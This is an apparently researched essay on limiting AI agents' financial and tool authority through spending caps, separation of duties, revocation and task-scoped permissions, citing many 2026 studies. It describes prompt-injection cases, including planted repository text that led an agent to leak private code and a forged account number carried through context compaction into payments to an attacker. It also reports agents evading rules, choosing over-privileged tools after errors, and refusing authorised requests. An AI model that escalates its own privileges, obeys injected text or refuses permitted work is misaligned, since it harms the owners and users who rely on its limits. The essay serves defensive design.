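  sign a transfer of the amount to the supplier's stored account
  delete the record only if signing failed

PROPOSE a payment or a change of bank details
  allow up to 20 a day
  takes effect only if the finance manager signs it with another key

CHANGE this policy, the supplier list or a purchase order
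  refuse; people do this from devices the agent cannot reach
```

To make a payment, the agent supplies only an invoice number. The amount has to fit a purchase order that a person approved, because anyone can send the company an invoice.

The weekly limit on each supplier catches split invoices and caps what a single dishonest supplier can gain without review at $10,000 a week. The overall bound is still $100,000 for a 36-hour revocation time, since many supplier records could be wrong at once. The bound would fail if someone took over the signing service, so the company should also have its bank or the smart account enforce the $50,000 limit.

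These rules cover every payment the agent might need to make. *Trident* (2026) considers a similar standing limit, up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, too broad to enforce alone, so it adds narrower limits for each task.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, warns that several agents can split a forbidden payment while each stays within its own rules. If the company runs a second invoice agent, the two agents' keys should share one budget.

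### What the limits cost

Every limit also blocks some legitimate payments. Suppose the company's invoices exceed the $50,000 limit on the last working day of each month, so 30 of them go to a reviewer each time. At $20 per review, this costs $7,200 a year. Raising the limit to $80,000 would avoid the reviews but increase the 36-hour bound from $100,000 to $160,000. With a 5% chance of a takeover each year, the expected loss rises by $3,000 a year. The higher limit is therefore cheaper on average, provided the company could survive losing $160,000. Spreading the payments over two days may be cheaper still.

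There is little evidence on how often real policies block legitimate work. Wang sets a target of blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate requests, but this is a hypothesis for future tests. Uchibeke's experiment couldn't measure this rate because every request in it came from an attack.

Policies also contain mistakes, and the dangerous ones are hard to notice. For example, USDC amounts are recorded in millionths of a dollar, or 6 decimal places, while many other tokens use 18. If someone writes the $10,000 USDC limit with 18 decimal places, the actual limit becomes ten quadrillion dollars, and legitimate payments still go through without revealing the error.

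An agent's rules can also permit more than they appear to. In Wang's design, an agent may have several policies, and an action passes if any one of them permits it. A forgotten temporary policy with a high limit therefore overrides a strict permanent one. An empty recipient list means that the agent can pay anyone, so deleting the last supplier from the list removes the restriction. Budgets are separate for each token, so an agent with a budget of $50,000 a day in each of two dollar tokens can spend $100,000 a day.

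Uchibeke tested the strictest payment configuration with a local copy of the rules that required a confirmation code in each payment. Uchibeke discloses that the published rules, which others would install, don't enforce this code, so the perfect result in that configuration isn't evidence about the published rules.

Someone also has to update the policy as suppliers come and go, and each change is an opportunity for fraud. Wang requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, but only an ordinary confirmation to add a recipient. For the invoice agent, adding a recipient is at least as dangerous, because a thief gains little from a larger budget that can go only to honest suppliers, but could use one false entry in the supplier list to steal the existing budget. The company should confirm a new supplier's account by calling a phone number it found independently, and should set an expiry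 date for every temporary exception when granting it.

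## Dividing authority between roles and agents

The invoice agent can't raise its own spending limits because only the finance manager can edit the policy, with a separate key. This follows separation of duties, an accounting rule that no single party should control every step of a sensitive operation. For agents, the rule mainly means that the party setting a limit should not act within it, and that a party able to stop an action should not be able to start one.

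A credential that can both set a limit and act within it effectively has no limit, as in the Lombard example. Many people and programs can safely hold a key that can only stop activity, but not a key that can also mint tokens.

Some agent software enforces such splits. In the runtime that *L3M* (2026) describes, an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. Developers can also have one agent build a program and another run it, so that the builder can't run its own code and the runner can't alter it. *ContextNest* (2026) applies a similar split to documents that agents rely on. In its governed mode, whoever writes a new version can't approve it for agents to use. The server checks this, so a modified app can't bypass it.

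In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system with four roles. A planner drafts each action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor checks the log. Of 117 attempts to evade the rules, 98.3% succeeded when the agent acted directly and 30.8% succeeded against the four roles. Adding a sandbox, which reduces the executor's authority by restricting the files it can reach, lowered the success rate to 7.7%, but the system then refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks.

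### Whether a second agent adds a check

An employee can't easily approve their own expenses, but an agent may be able to approve its own request by sending it through another agent, according to an industry analysis that Jing cites. If an invoice agent can tell a second agent what to approve, the second agent's approval isn't an independent check.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by finding the smallest group of people and programs that can bring about a given outcome. If an agent can make a payment alone, the group has one member, and if it also needs a reviewer, the group has two. The paper applies the measure to three coding agents and 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder.

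OpenAI's Codex could bring about nearly the same outcomes with or without an approval requirement (597 and 599, respectively). The assistant could bring about all of them alone in full-access mode, but only 53% when some actions needed a reviewer. In the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI, adding a second model as reviewer raised the average size of the group needed to bring about an outcome from 1.86 to 2.84 members, but did not change which outcomes were possible.

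Other added agents provided no check. The helpers that Codex creates inherit its permissions, so each can do alone whatever the main assistant can do alone. In the coding agent OpenCode, a helper meant for exploring code had as much authority as the main assistant. Chen and colleagues call this replication of authority, as opposed to separation.

Giving several agents the same signing authority makes a takeover more likely. If five agents can each pay alone and each has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one takeover is 9.6%. If a payment instead needs two particular agents, the chance that an attacker controls both is 0.04%, provided the takeovers are independent. They probably aren't if both agents run the same model and read the same invoice. The number of approvals required also doesn't measure how careful each reviewer is.

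### The four roles of a Morpho vault

A vault on the lending protocol Morpho pools depositors' money and lends it in several markets. Version 2 of the vault contract divides control among four roles. The contract's limits are the same whether a person, a conventional bot or a language-model agent holds a role. The table is based on Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*.

| Role | Powers | Delay | Documented impact of compromise | Suggested key |
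|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Appoints the Curator and the Sentinels | None | Full loss of administrative control | A multisig, such as four of six |
| Curator | Approves places to lend, sets caps and fees, appoints Allocators | A timelock on most changes, none for lowering a cap | Riskier settings once the timelock ends | A multisig, such as three of five |
| Allocator | Moves money between approved places, within the caps | None | Poor returns or a temporary shortage of cash | A single key that a bot operates, or a fast multisig |
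| Sentinel | Cancels pending changes, lowers caps, takes money out of markets | None | "Minimal" | A single online key, a governance contract or a trusted third party |

The Owner rarely needs to act, so collecting four signatures is a small burden. The Allocator may need to act many times a day, and the documentation allows a bot to hold a key for this role because the Curator has already set the caps. An agent that manages the vault's lending should therefore have only the Allocator role.

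The documentation understates the damage a compromised Allocator could do, though. Suppose a $100 million vault has a $20 million cap on a market that lends against one token. If the token collapses while the market still values it at a dollar, as happened with USR, a compromised Allocator could move $20 million into the market, where others could borrow it against worthless collateral. Morpho's *Risk & Security Documentation* warns that a faulty price source can cause losses for any vault that depends on it. An auditor should calculate the Allocator's worst-case loss by adding up the caps on all markets that could fail together.

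The delays in the table also depend on the vault's configuration. Morpho's *Configure Vault V2 Roles* explains that the Curator can make a change at once if the function's timelock is zero. Descriptions of the roles can also differ. Gauntlet's *Roles & Capabilities* lists setting the limit on the vault's growth rate as a delayed power of the Curator, while Morpho gives it to the Allocator with no delay. An auditor should check the contract itself and the timelock on each function.

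The Owner can't move money or change a cap, but its appointments take effect immediately. A thief with the Owner's keys could remove every Sentinel and then appoint an accomplice as Curator. The accomplice would still have to wait for the timelocks, but nobody could cancel the changes, so depositors would have to withdraw before they took effect. ChainSecurity's *Morpho Vault V2* (2025), an audit of the code, credits the role system with "reasonable resilience against corrupt administrators", which seems fair as long as depositors monitor pending changes.

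*Supervisor v2*, by the vault manager Steakhouse Financial, describes a contract that adds protection against a bad Owner. The contract holds both the Owner and Sentinel roles and can't remove itself as Sentinel. It delays the more serious Owner actions so that guardians can veto them. It still allows an immediate change of Curator, which is useful for removing a bad Curator but could also be used to install one.

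### How much harm a stop-only role can do

A Sentinel can't raise a cap or lend money, so it can't send deposits to a thief. Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* describes the worst a compromised Sentinel can do as denial of service with no loss of assets, but this leaves out some costs.

The first is lost income. A compromised Sentinel can set every cap to zero and take all the available money out of the markets, where it was earning interest. Lowering a cap is instant, but raising it again has to wait for the timelock. If a $100 million vault earns 5% a year, each idle day costs about $13,700. If the Owner takes a day to remove the Sentinel and the caps then take seven days to restore, depositors lose about $110,000.

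The Sentinel can also cancel every change the Curator proposes, including higher caps, corrected fees and the removal of a compromised Allocator. The Curator can't overrule the Sentinel, but the Owner can remove it as soon as enough of the Owner's signers have responded.

Depositors can also lose principal. A failing market may keep recording interest that borrowers will never pay, which makes the vault's shares look more valuable than they are. Depositors who leave first then take more than their fair share. Morpho therefore advises freezing the share price before taking money out of the market, but a malicious Sentinel could skip the freeze.

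For example, suppose a vault records $100 million but can recover only $90 million. If everyone shared the loss, each depositor would lose 10%. If the Sentinel makes $40 million available and the first depositors withdraw it at the recorded price, the others hold claims of $60 million on the remaining $50 million and lose 16.7%. A thief who owned shares could profit by withdrawing first. Depositors can already force money out of a market by paying a penalty, so the Sentinel only makes this cheaper. An honest Sentinel could also cause these uneven losses by mistake, because only an Allocator can freeze the share price.

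"Minimal" is therefore accurate only in comparison with the other roles. For this vault, an auditor should record about $110,000 in lost income, plus a possible transfer of losses between depositors. The role still suits an agent, since speed matters and the agent can't use it to steal deposits. But monthly false alarms that emptied the vault would cost more than $1 million a year. Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App* advises acting on one market where that is enough. A contract placed between the agent and the Sentinel role could enforce this by letting the agent close one market on its own but requiring a person's signature to close them all.

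### From a single key to no administrator

Trail of Bits sort the administration of smart contracts into four maturity levels. An agent's key has a different worst case at each one.

| Level | Control of the system | An agent's key at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One key has every administrative power | The agent can upgrade the code and take everything |
| 2 | One multisig has every power | The agent's key is one of several signatures, but even a routine request goes through an account that can upgrade the code |
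| 3 | Separate roles, with timelocks on dangerous changes | The agent has one narrow role, such as pausing, or proposes routine changes |
| 4 | Almost no administrative powers exist | The agent can act only as an ordinary user |

Level 3 needs at least four roles. A core role upgrades contracts and requires many signers and a long delay. An operations role changes everyday settings and requires fewer signers and a shorter delay. A pause guardian can act with few signatures and no delay, and a cancel guardian can stop a change waiting in a timelock. Trail of Bits place the lending protocols Aave and Compound at this level.

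None of these four roles suits an agent that has to move money every hour. The operations role would make it wait for a timelock and other signers, and the guardians can only stop actions. Morpho's Allocator role does suit such an agent, because it can act immediately within limits that someone else sets.

One system can also be at different levels for different functions. Resolv required several signatures to pause its contracts or grant a role, which is level 2, but a single key could mint without limit, which is level 1. An auditor should rate each function the agent can reach separately, because an overall rating would have hidden the fact that one key controlled minting.

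More roles also mean more settings to get wrong. Trail of Bits expects emergency pauses to become less useful because attackers increasingly submit transactions privately, which gives defenders no warning. Level 4 avoids both problems by removing administrators, but then nobody can pause the system or repair a bug, and users must move their money to a new version themselves. A company treasury can't reach level 4 because someone has to be able to pay suppliers.

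### When separate permissions combine

Dividing powers between agents doesn't help if one agent can steer another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find combinations of agents where this is possible. Least privilege limits what each agent can do directly, and "least autonomy" also limits what it can bring about through the agents it influences.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and so on. The distance between actions on two different resources is

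d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is the higher of the two resources' sensitivity multipliers, which are between 1 and 2. Actions on the same resource have distance zero. Each extra level that two resources share divides the distance by four, so a large distance means that the actions belong to distant parts of the company.

Next comes a graph of influence between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

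1. The first agent can write something that the second can read, or the two can communicate directly.
2. The influence potential is at least a threshold, θ, that the company has chosen. For a shared record, this potential is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read.

Suppose a finance agent writes a record of the software licences that customers have paid for. A licensing agent reads the record, then reads a signing key in the engineering department and issues the licences. Finance and Engineering both belong to the Operations division, at depth 1, and the key has a multiplier of 1.75:

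| Written by the finance agent | Read by the licensing agent | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Licence record | Licence record | 0 |
| Licence record | Signing key | 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875 |

The influence potential is therefore 0.21875. This equals the threshold θ in Parisel's own example, which uses the same weights, and reaching the threshold is enough for an arrow. Someone who controls the finance agent may be able to get false licences signed, even though the agent has no access to the key.

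A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. The distance between any two actions an agent can take, or reach by following arrows, must not exceed a second chosen limit. The company must have explicitly allowed every arrow. And no two agents may form one of several dangerous combinations, such as an agent that requests access and can also influence the agent that approves it. This combination matters for separation of duties because an approver who relies on evidence written by the requester isn't an independent check.

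The method can miss serious risks. Suppose one agent edits supplier records, and a payment agent reads only those records before paying. A false bank account in the records could send the company's money to a thief, yet the influence potential is zero because, for a shared record, the formula counts only what the second agent reads, and the payment is something it writes. If the two agents can also communicate directly, the formula counts all their actions. But if the records and the treasury are both in Finance, the distance is only 1.75 × 2^−5, or about 0.055, so there is still no arrow.

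Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't measure how harmful an action is. For example, reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. The method also covers only configuration. It doesn't represent time, conditional approvals or revocation delays, and an arrow doesn't mean that one agent has ever influenced the other.

The results depend heavily on the tree, multipliers and threshold, all of which the company chooses. If Finance and Engineering did not share a division, the licensing distance would be 0.875, four times as high, even though nobody's permissions had changed. Raising θ to 0.22 would remove the original arrow. An auditor should therefore start with a map of permissions that includes every link, like Miller and Shapiro's, and use the distances only to decide which links to examine first.

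### Revoking an agent's authority

Someone has to be able to withdraw each role, and shouldn't need the agent's cooperation to do it. In a Morpho vault, the Owner can replace the Curator or a Sentinel immediately, but nobody can remove a compromised Owner. Only the Curator can remove an Allocator, and the removal may have to wait for a timelock because the same function appoints and removes Allocators. Morpho therefore advises setting all caps to zero in the meantime, which stops the Allocator from lending but also stops the vault's normal work.

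A removed Curator's proposals remain pending until someone cancels them. The security firm Cantina found a related weakness in an audit of another contract with timelocks. A malicious owner could submit many changes, which guardians had to cancel one at a time. Cantina recommended a single switch that stops everything, and the developers have fixed the problem.

How many calls an agent can still make after revocation depends on how its token works. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent making 100 calls a second:

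| How the system ends access | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 seconds | 6,000 |
| The server checks the token when the agent uses it | 2,400 |
| The system sends a cancellation, which takes 5 seconds to arrive | 500 |
| The token allows 50 calls before the agent needs a new one | 50 |

The last limit holds however fast the agent works, but it is 50 calls per token, so an agent with ten tokens could make 500 calls. It also restricts the number of calls, not the amount paid. Fifty payments of $10,000 would still total $500,000, so the invoice agent would need a token that allows only five calls.

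### Work that continues after a stop

Cancelling an agent's task may not stop everything the agent has started. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In five of them, one action could go ahead while a parallel one was waiting for approval. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 test runs. On more ordinary tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear.

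Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that revocation can be incomplete even after an owner has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen that the agent's process has ended. If the agent has already put a message in another system's queue, that system can still act on it. A second agent may also have a credential that the first one issued before the revocation.

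Under a contract proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This gives the owner a clear legal right, but each receiving system still has to refuse the credentials. For the invoice agent, the company could revoke authority in this order:

1. Block the agent's payments at the signing service and the smart account, where they take effect.
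2. Cancel the agent's key and prevent it from obtaining a new one.
3. Cancel every credential that the agent has issued to other agents.
4. Find all queued and scheduled payments, then cancel each one or record that it has already gone out.
5. Try to pay with each old credential and confirm that the attempt fails.

If a bank can't say whether it will still make a scheduled payment, the company should treat the revocation as incomplete. Zhu and Wang use a separate result, "indeterminate", for such cases, so that a system can't report success just because it has stopped waiting. They also warn against deleting an agent that does authorised work for someone else. The company should withdraw only the authority it gave.

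Automatic revocation can be faster than waiting for a person to notice. In *Optional Traps* (2026), the defenders left decoy credentials where attacking agents would find them, and the system revoked the access of any agent that used one. The system caught three agents within 39, 54 and 59 seconds of offering the decoy, and refused all 58 of their later requests. In another trial, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the decoy and lost its access. A company that uses decoys therefore needs a quick way to restore an agent's access after a mistake.

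### Rehearsing a revocation

A written procedure can look correct and still fail. Jing found four defects in the governance system described above, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One let an agent swap a file after approval, and another let it use the same approval twice.

The company can rehearse revoking an agent's authority with the real systems and very small payments. At a quiet time, such as a Sunday night, someone uses the agent's key to send $1 to an account that the company owns. They also schedule a second $1 payment and give a helper agent its own credential. The staff on duty must then notice the problem and revoke the agent's authority using only the written instructions. The rehearsal ends when the agent's key and the helper's credential have both failed and the scheduled payment has not gone out.

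The time measured in the rehearsal replaces the assumed revocation time in the damage formula. If the rehearsal takes 50 hours instead of 36, the worst case for the invoice agent rises from $100,000 to $150,000. Staff who expect a rehearsal will probably notice the payment sooner than they would notice a real fraud, so only a few people should know the date. The company should repeat the rehearsal whenever the agent gains a new credential or a key holder leaves, and should also measure how long it takes to restore the agent's access.

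## Fitting permissions to each task

The invoice agent does one job, so its owner can set limits that suit every task. Many other agents do dozens of jobs for the same person, and permissions wide enough for all those jobs are much too wide for any one of them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools there. For a user with 50 repositories, that is two out of roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. Excess access enabled one reported attack, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent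 to publish its user's private code.

A token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A user who has to expand the token's permissions several times a day will probably grant broad permissions and leave them in place.

### What role limits leave open

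Companies usually set permissions by role, so everyone in finance gets whatever finance staff might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how many more permissions a company could remove by setting them for each task instead. Noyan used 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label showing which of 15 permissions it needs. The most dangerous permissions count for three points, moderate ones for two and mild ones for one, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

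A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, read each request and predicted the permissions it needed. The other 100 tasks gave these results:

| Limits on the agent | Average points left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% |
| Department role | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Department role and task | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Few companies give an agent every permission, so the role limit is the more realistic baseline. Compared with that baseline, the task limits removed 78% of the points.

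However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and such losses improve the score. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to average at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

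Noyan also wrote rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Without the task model, these rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but failed because the department's role included both. A check that refuses one permission only after the agent has used the other should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

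### Rules written in advance

Noyan's model predicts permissions from the text of a request. A company can also have its staff write them down beforehand:

1. An administrator sorts the expected work into classes, such as "summarise issues" and "fix a build".
2. For each class, the administrator lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may pass.
3. When a request arrives, software matches it to a class.
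4. A checker between the agent and its tools refuses every call that the list for that class doesn't allow.

Progent, a 2025 system for controlling agents' tool calls, can enforce such lists. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote Progent templates for each class of task in three sets of simulated tests. Agents completed 76.3% of the tasks with the templates and 79.4% when they could use every tool. Luo and colleagues blame the templates for failures on unanticipated tasks.

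A person can read and test written rules before the agent sees any untrusted text, and a prompt injection can't rewrite them. However, someone has to keep the rules up to date, and more varied work requires more task classes.

### Permissions derived from the request

Progent can also produce a policy automatically. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, describe the steps:

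1. The user sends a request.
2. Before the agent runs any tool, a language model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't read any emails or documents.
3. The model writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and restricts their arguments. If the user asks what they spent in March, the policy might allow the agent to read transactions but not to transfer money.
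4. A proxy checks each of the agent's calls against the policy.

MiniScope similarly derives and enforces the smallest set of OAuth-style scopes that a task needs, according to *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Because scopes usually restrict functions and not their arguments, these limits may be looser than a Progent policy that names the payee.

These systems also have to set how long a policy lasts. Progent's integrations derive the policy once per session. Fei and colleagues tested this approach in 60 sessions where the user asked for two different things. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions when it kept the policy from the first request, and in 41 when it got a new policy for each request. A useful system therefore has to derive permissions repeatedly, and each time it has to identify which words came from the user.

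### Permissions learned by removing tools

Another approach is to base permissions on the tools the agent used in the past, but it may not have needed all of them. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) makes this point about records of successful tasks. An agent may have opened several files when one would have been enough.

PRISM, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, tests the need for each tool by taking it away:

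1. PRISM runs the tasks in a sandbox, a simulated environment that it can reset, with every tool available.
2. It removes some tools, resets the sandbox and runs a task again. A tool's necessity is the task's success rate with the tool minus its success rate without it.
3. It trains a model on these results to predict success with combinations it hasn't tried. Even 29 tools allow more than 500 million combinations, while PRISM makes only 512 runs for each set of tests.
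4. It groups tasks with similar needs into a few roles.
5. For each role, it searches for a set of tools that keeps predicted success above a chosen level while leaving an attacker as little as possible to reach.
6. When a new task arrives, a classifier assigns it a role from the task description alone. If the classifier can't decide between two roles, PRISM grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the others.

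In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time. Its success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, because the assistant could read copies of the logs elsewhere. An administrator who relied on usage records might still have kept the command line, because the assistant had used it in 31% of its runs.

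Across all three sets of tests, which contain 325 tasks and 160 tools, the averages were:

| | Every tool | Progent with written templates | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Usable tools | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius, as PRISM defines it | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Attacks that led to a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The last row comes from 486 prompt injections in AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. PRISM's 1.2-point drop in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with Progent is less certain because it depends on how well Luo and colleagues wrote the rival system's templates.

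PRISM also did worse with more tools and more dangerous ones. On ToolEmu, where nearly half the tools are high-risk, agents completed 71.3% of tasks, with a blast radius of 23.6%.

### What PRISM's blast radius counts

PRISM's measure of blast radius is a share of tools. Luo and colleagues first draw a map with an arrow from one tool to another if the output of the first can serve as a required input of the second. They add an arrow if a piece of text, such as a password, often passed between the two tools in earlier runs. An attacker starts at one of the agent's permitted tools and follows the arrows through the others. The blast radius is then

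high-risk tools the attacker can reach ÷ all high-risk tools

for the starting point that gives the highest result. The assistant with 47 tools had 21 high-risk ones. After PRISM's cuts, an attacker could reach only the tool for creating reports, so the blast radius was 1/21, or about 5%.

PRISM's blast radius doesn't measure the size of the damage. If the one remaining tool could pay any amount from a $40 million treasury, the blast radius would still be about 5%, but the worst-case loss would be $40 million. An auditor can use PRISM to remove unnecessary tools, but still has to calculate the worst case for each tool that remains.

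The arrows may also understate the danger. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can call any tool it holds, even one that receives no information from the tool where the attack began, so a cautious auditor would count every high-risk tool in the role. The 6.1% attack rate is better evidence of protection because it doesn't depend on the map, although nobody designed those attacks to defeat PRISM. Most of the attacks that still worked targeted tasks that needed permission to make changes.

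PRISM's results also depend on the sandbox. Luo and colleagues warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of outputs than real ones, so a tool that seems unnecessary in tests may be essential during an unusual fault. They used four language models from 2024, and newer models may complete the same tasks with different tools.

### Letting a model choose

All three methods limit which tools an agent can use, but the model still chooses among the permitted ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make that choice. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 invented scenarios, each with six tools that can all complete the task. Three have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task needs. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can submit the change through the personnel system or write directly to the employee database,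 which skips the usual checks.

The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first but would work on a second attempt. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

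Agents chose more powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A short outage could therefore lead an agent to use far more authority than usual, even without an attack.

Newer models may be better at choosing tools, but an owner shouldn't let the model decide how much authority it receives. If a powerful tool is only a fallback, the owner can remove it or require approval to use it. After a temporary error, the agent should retry the same tool.

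Labelling tools by privilege can help a model choose among them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled each ToolPrivBench tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. Across eight models, the labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. Labels in the same format about response times didn't have this effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked best. One model then completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In the remaining scenarios, it used a powerful tool or didn't finish.

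Models also have trouble writing permission lists. AuthBench tests whether they can produce the smallest set of permissions a task needs. According to *From Procedures to Permissions*, coding agents tested on it often leave out permissions they need and include ones they don't. Training can reduce the excess. The same paper describes a model trained on examples that link each step of a job to the files and tools it requires. When the model gave permissions to helper agents, the precision of its file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and it completed 56.6% of tasks instead of 45.0%. About 40% of the file access it granted was still unnecessary.

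### Refusing the right requests

SudoBench, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell an authorised request from an unauthorised one. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which the user's words and the documents stay the same but one fact about authority changes. For example, a memo asking the agent to send out a client list might come from a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent should send the list only in the first case. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

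Ten models achieved these average results:

| Information and checks | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Neither the source nor the user's permissions | 5.8% |
| A label showing who wrote each document | 20.1% |
| A list of permissions | 45.9% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Both, with every unauthorised call blocked | 62.9% |

Siu and colleagues chose the first condition because it matches what four open-source agent systems give their models. They calculated the last row by assuming a perfect checker. For requests that come from documents, such a checker would have to identify which text caused each call, and few systems track this.

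Even with the perfect checker, more than a third of pairs fail, because a checker can only block actions and the models also refused or failed to finish authorised requests. They failed 37% to 39% of these requests in every condition. In a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused in 22% because the material was sensitive, without mentioning whether the user had permission.

The models also made different mistakes. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. A strict outside checker would therefore help Grok 4.20 much more than GPT-5.4.

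### Borrowing authority for a limited time

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent keeps a small set of permissions and borrows others when it needs them. The owner decides in advance what the agent may borrow. Some combinations are never allowed. In their example, no session may combine text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out. The ban still applies after the agent returns a permission, because the model may retain what it read.

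Borrowing uses up a budget, which refills over time. The cost per minute is

cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. For a combination of three elements, s is 1.5 when the session contains one of them and 3 when it contains two.

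Suppose the assistant has read public issues and must now fix a failing build in the same repository. Because it has already seen text from strangers, reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access also gives it a way to send information out, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together then use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or about 14 if the assistant asks for write access separately, because repeated requests add units.

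If the agent reads for six minutes to find the problem and then holds both permissions for six minutes to fix it, it uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. Holding both from the start for 20 minutes would use 240. The agent sees these figures, so it can choose the plan that uses fewer units. If it ignores them, it still loses all its borrowed permissions when the budget runs out.

The budget limits the total authority the agent can borrow, measured as power multiplied by time. Over any period, the agent can't borrow more than the budget at the start plus whatever the system or the owner adds. If the budget starts at 600 units and refills at five a minute, the agent can borrow at most 900 units in an hour, unless the owner approves more.

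Fitting permissions to each task limits an agent's access, but the agent can still do a lot of harm within those limits. In an illustrative simulation, an agent under an attacker's control borrowed read access to eight private repositories and held each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. The ban on certain combinations of permissions prevented it from publishing the code. A large payment takes only seconds, so the proposal would ban such irreversible actions or require approval each time.

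Elastic least privilege is still a concept. Its inventors chose the numbers in their simulation to show how the system would behave, and they haven't tested whether it reduces harm or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

### When untrusted text shapes the permission

A correctly enforced permission gives no protection if an attacker's text influenced what it allows. Noyan says that a task model will grant too much if someone has tampered with the task description. The classifier that assigns PRISM's roles also depends on that description. Progent avoids the problem by reading only the user's request, as long as that text really came from the user.

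In November 2026, Fei and colleagues showed that a routine feature of long-running agents can break this condition. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a model, a step called context compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex put this summary in the place of a user message. The summary may repeat content from emails and documents, but a system like Progent would treat all of it as the user's request.

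In one test, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice and put a different account number in it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. With a different model writing the policies, the figure was 59%. Policies derived from the user's messages never allowed a payment to that account. When Fei and colleagues ran an agent under the policies derived from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

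Recent models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious when they wrote a summary. They rarely marked false data, since a false account number looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove that this sets a limit on any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it:

chance of accepting a genuine record − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ TV

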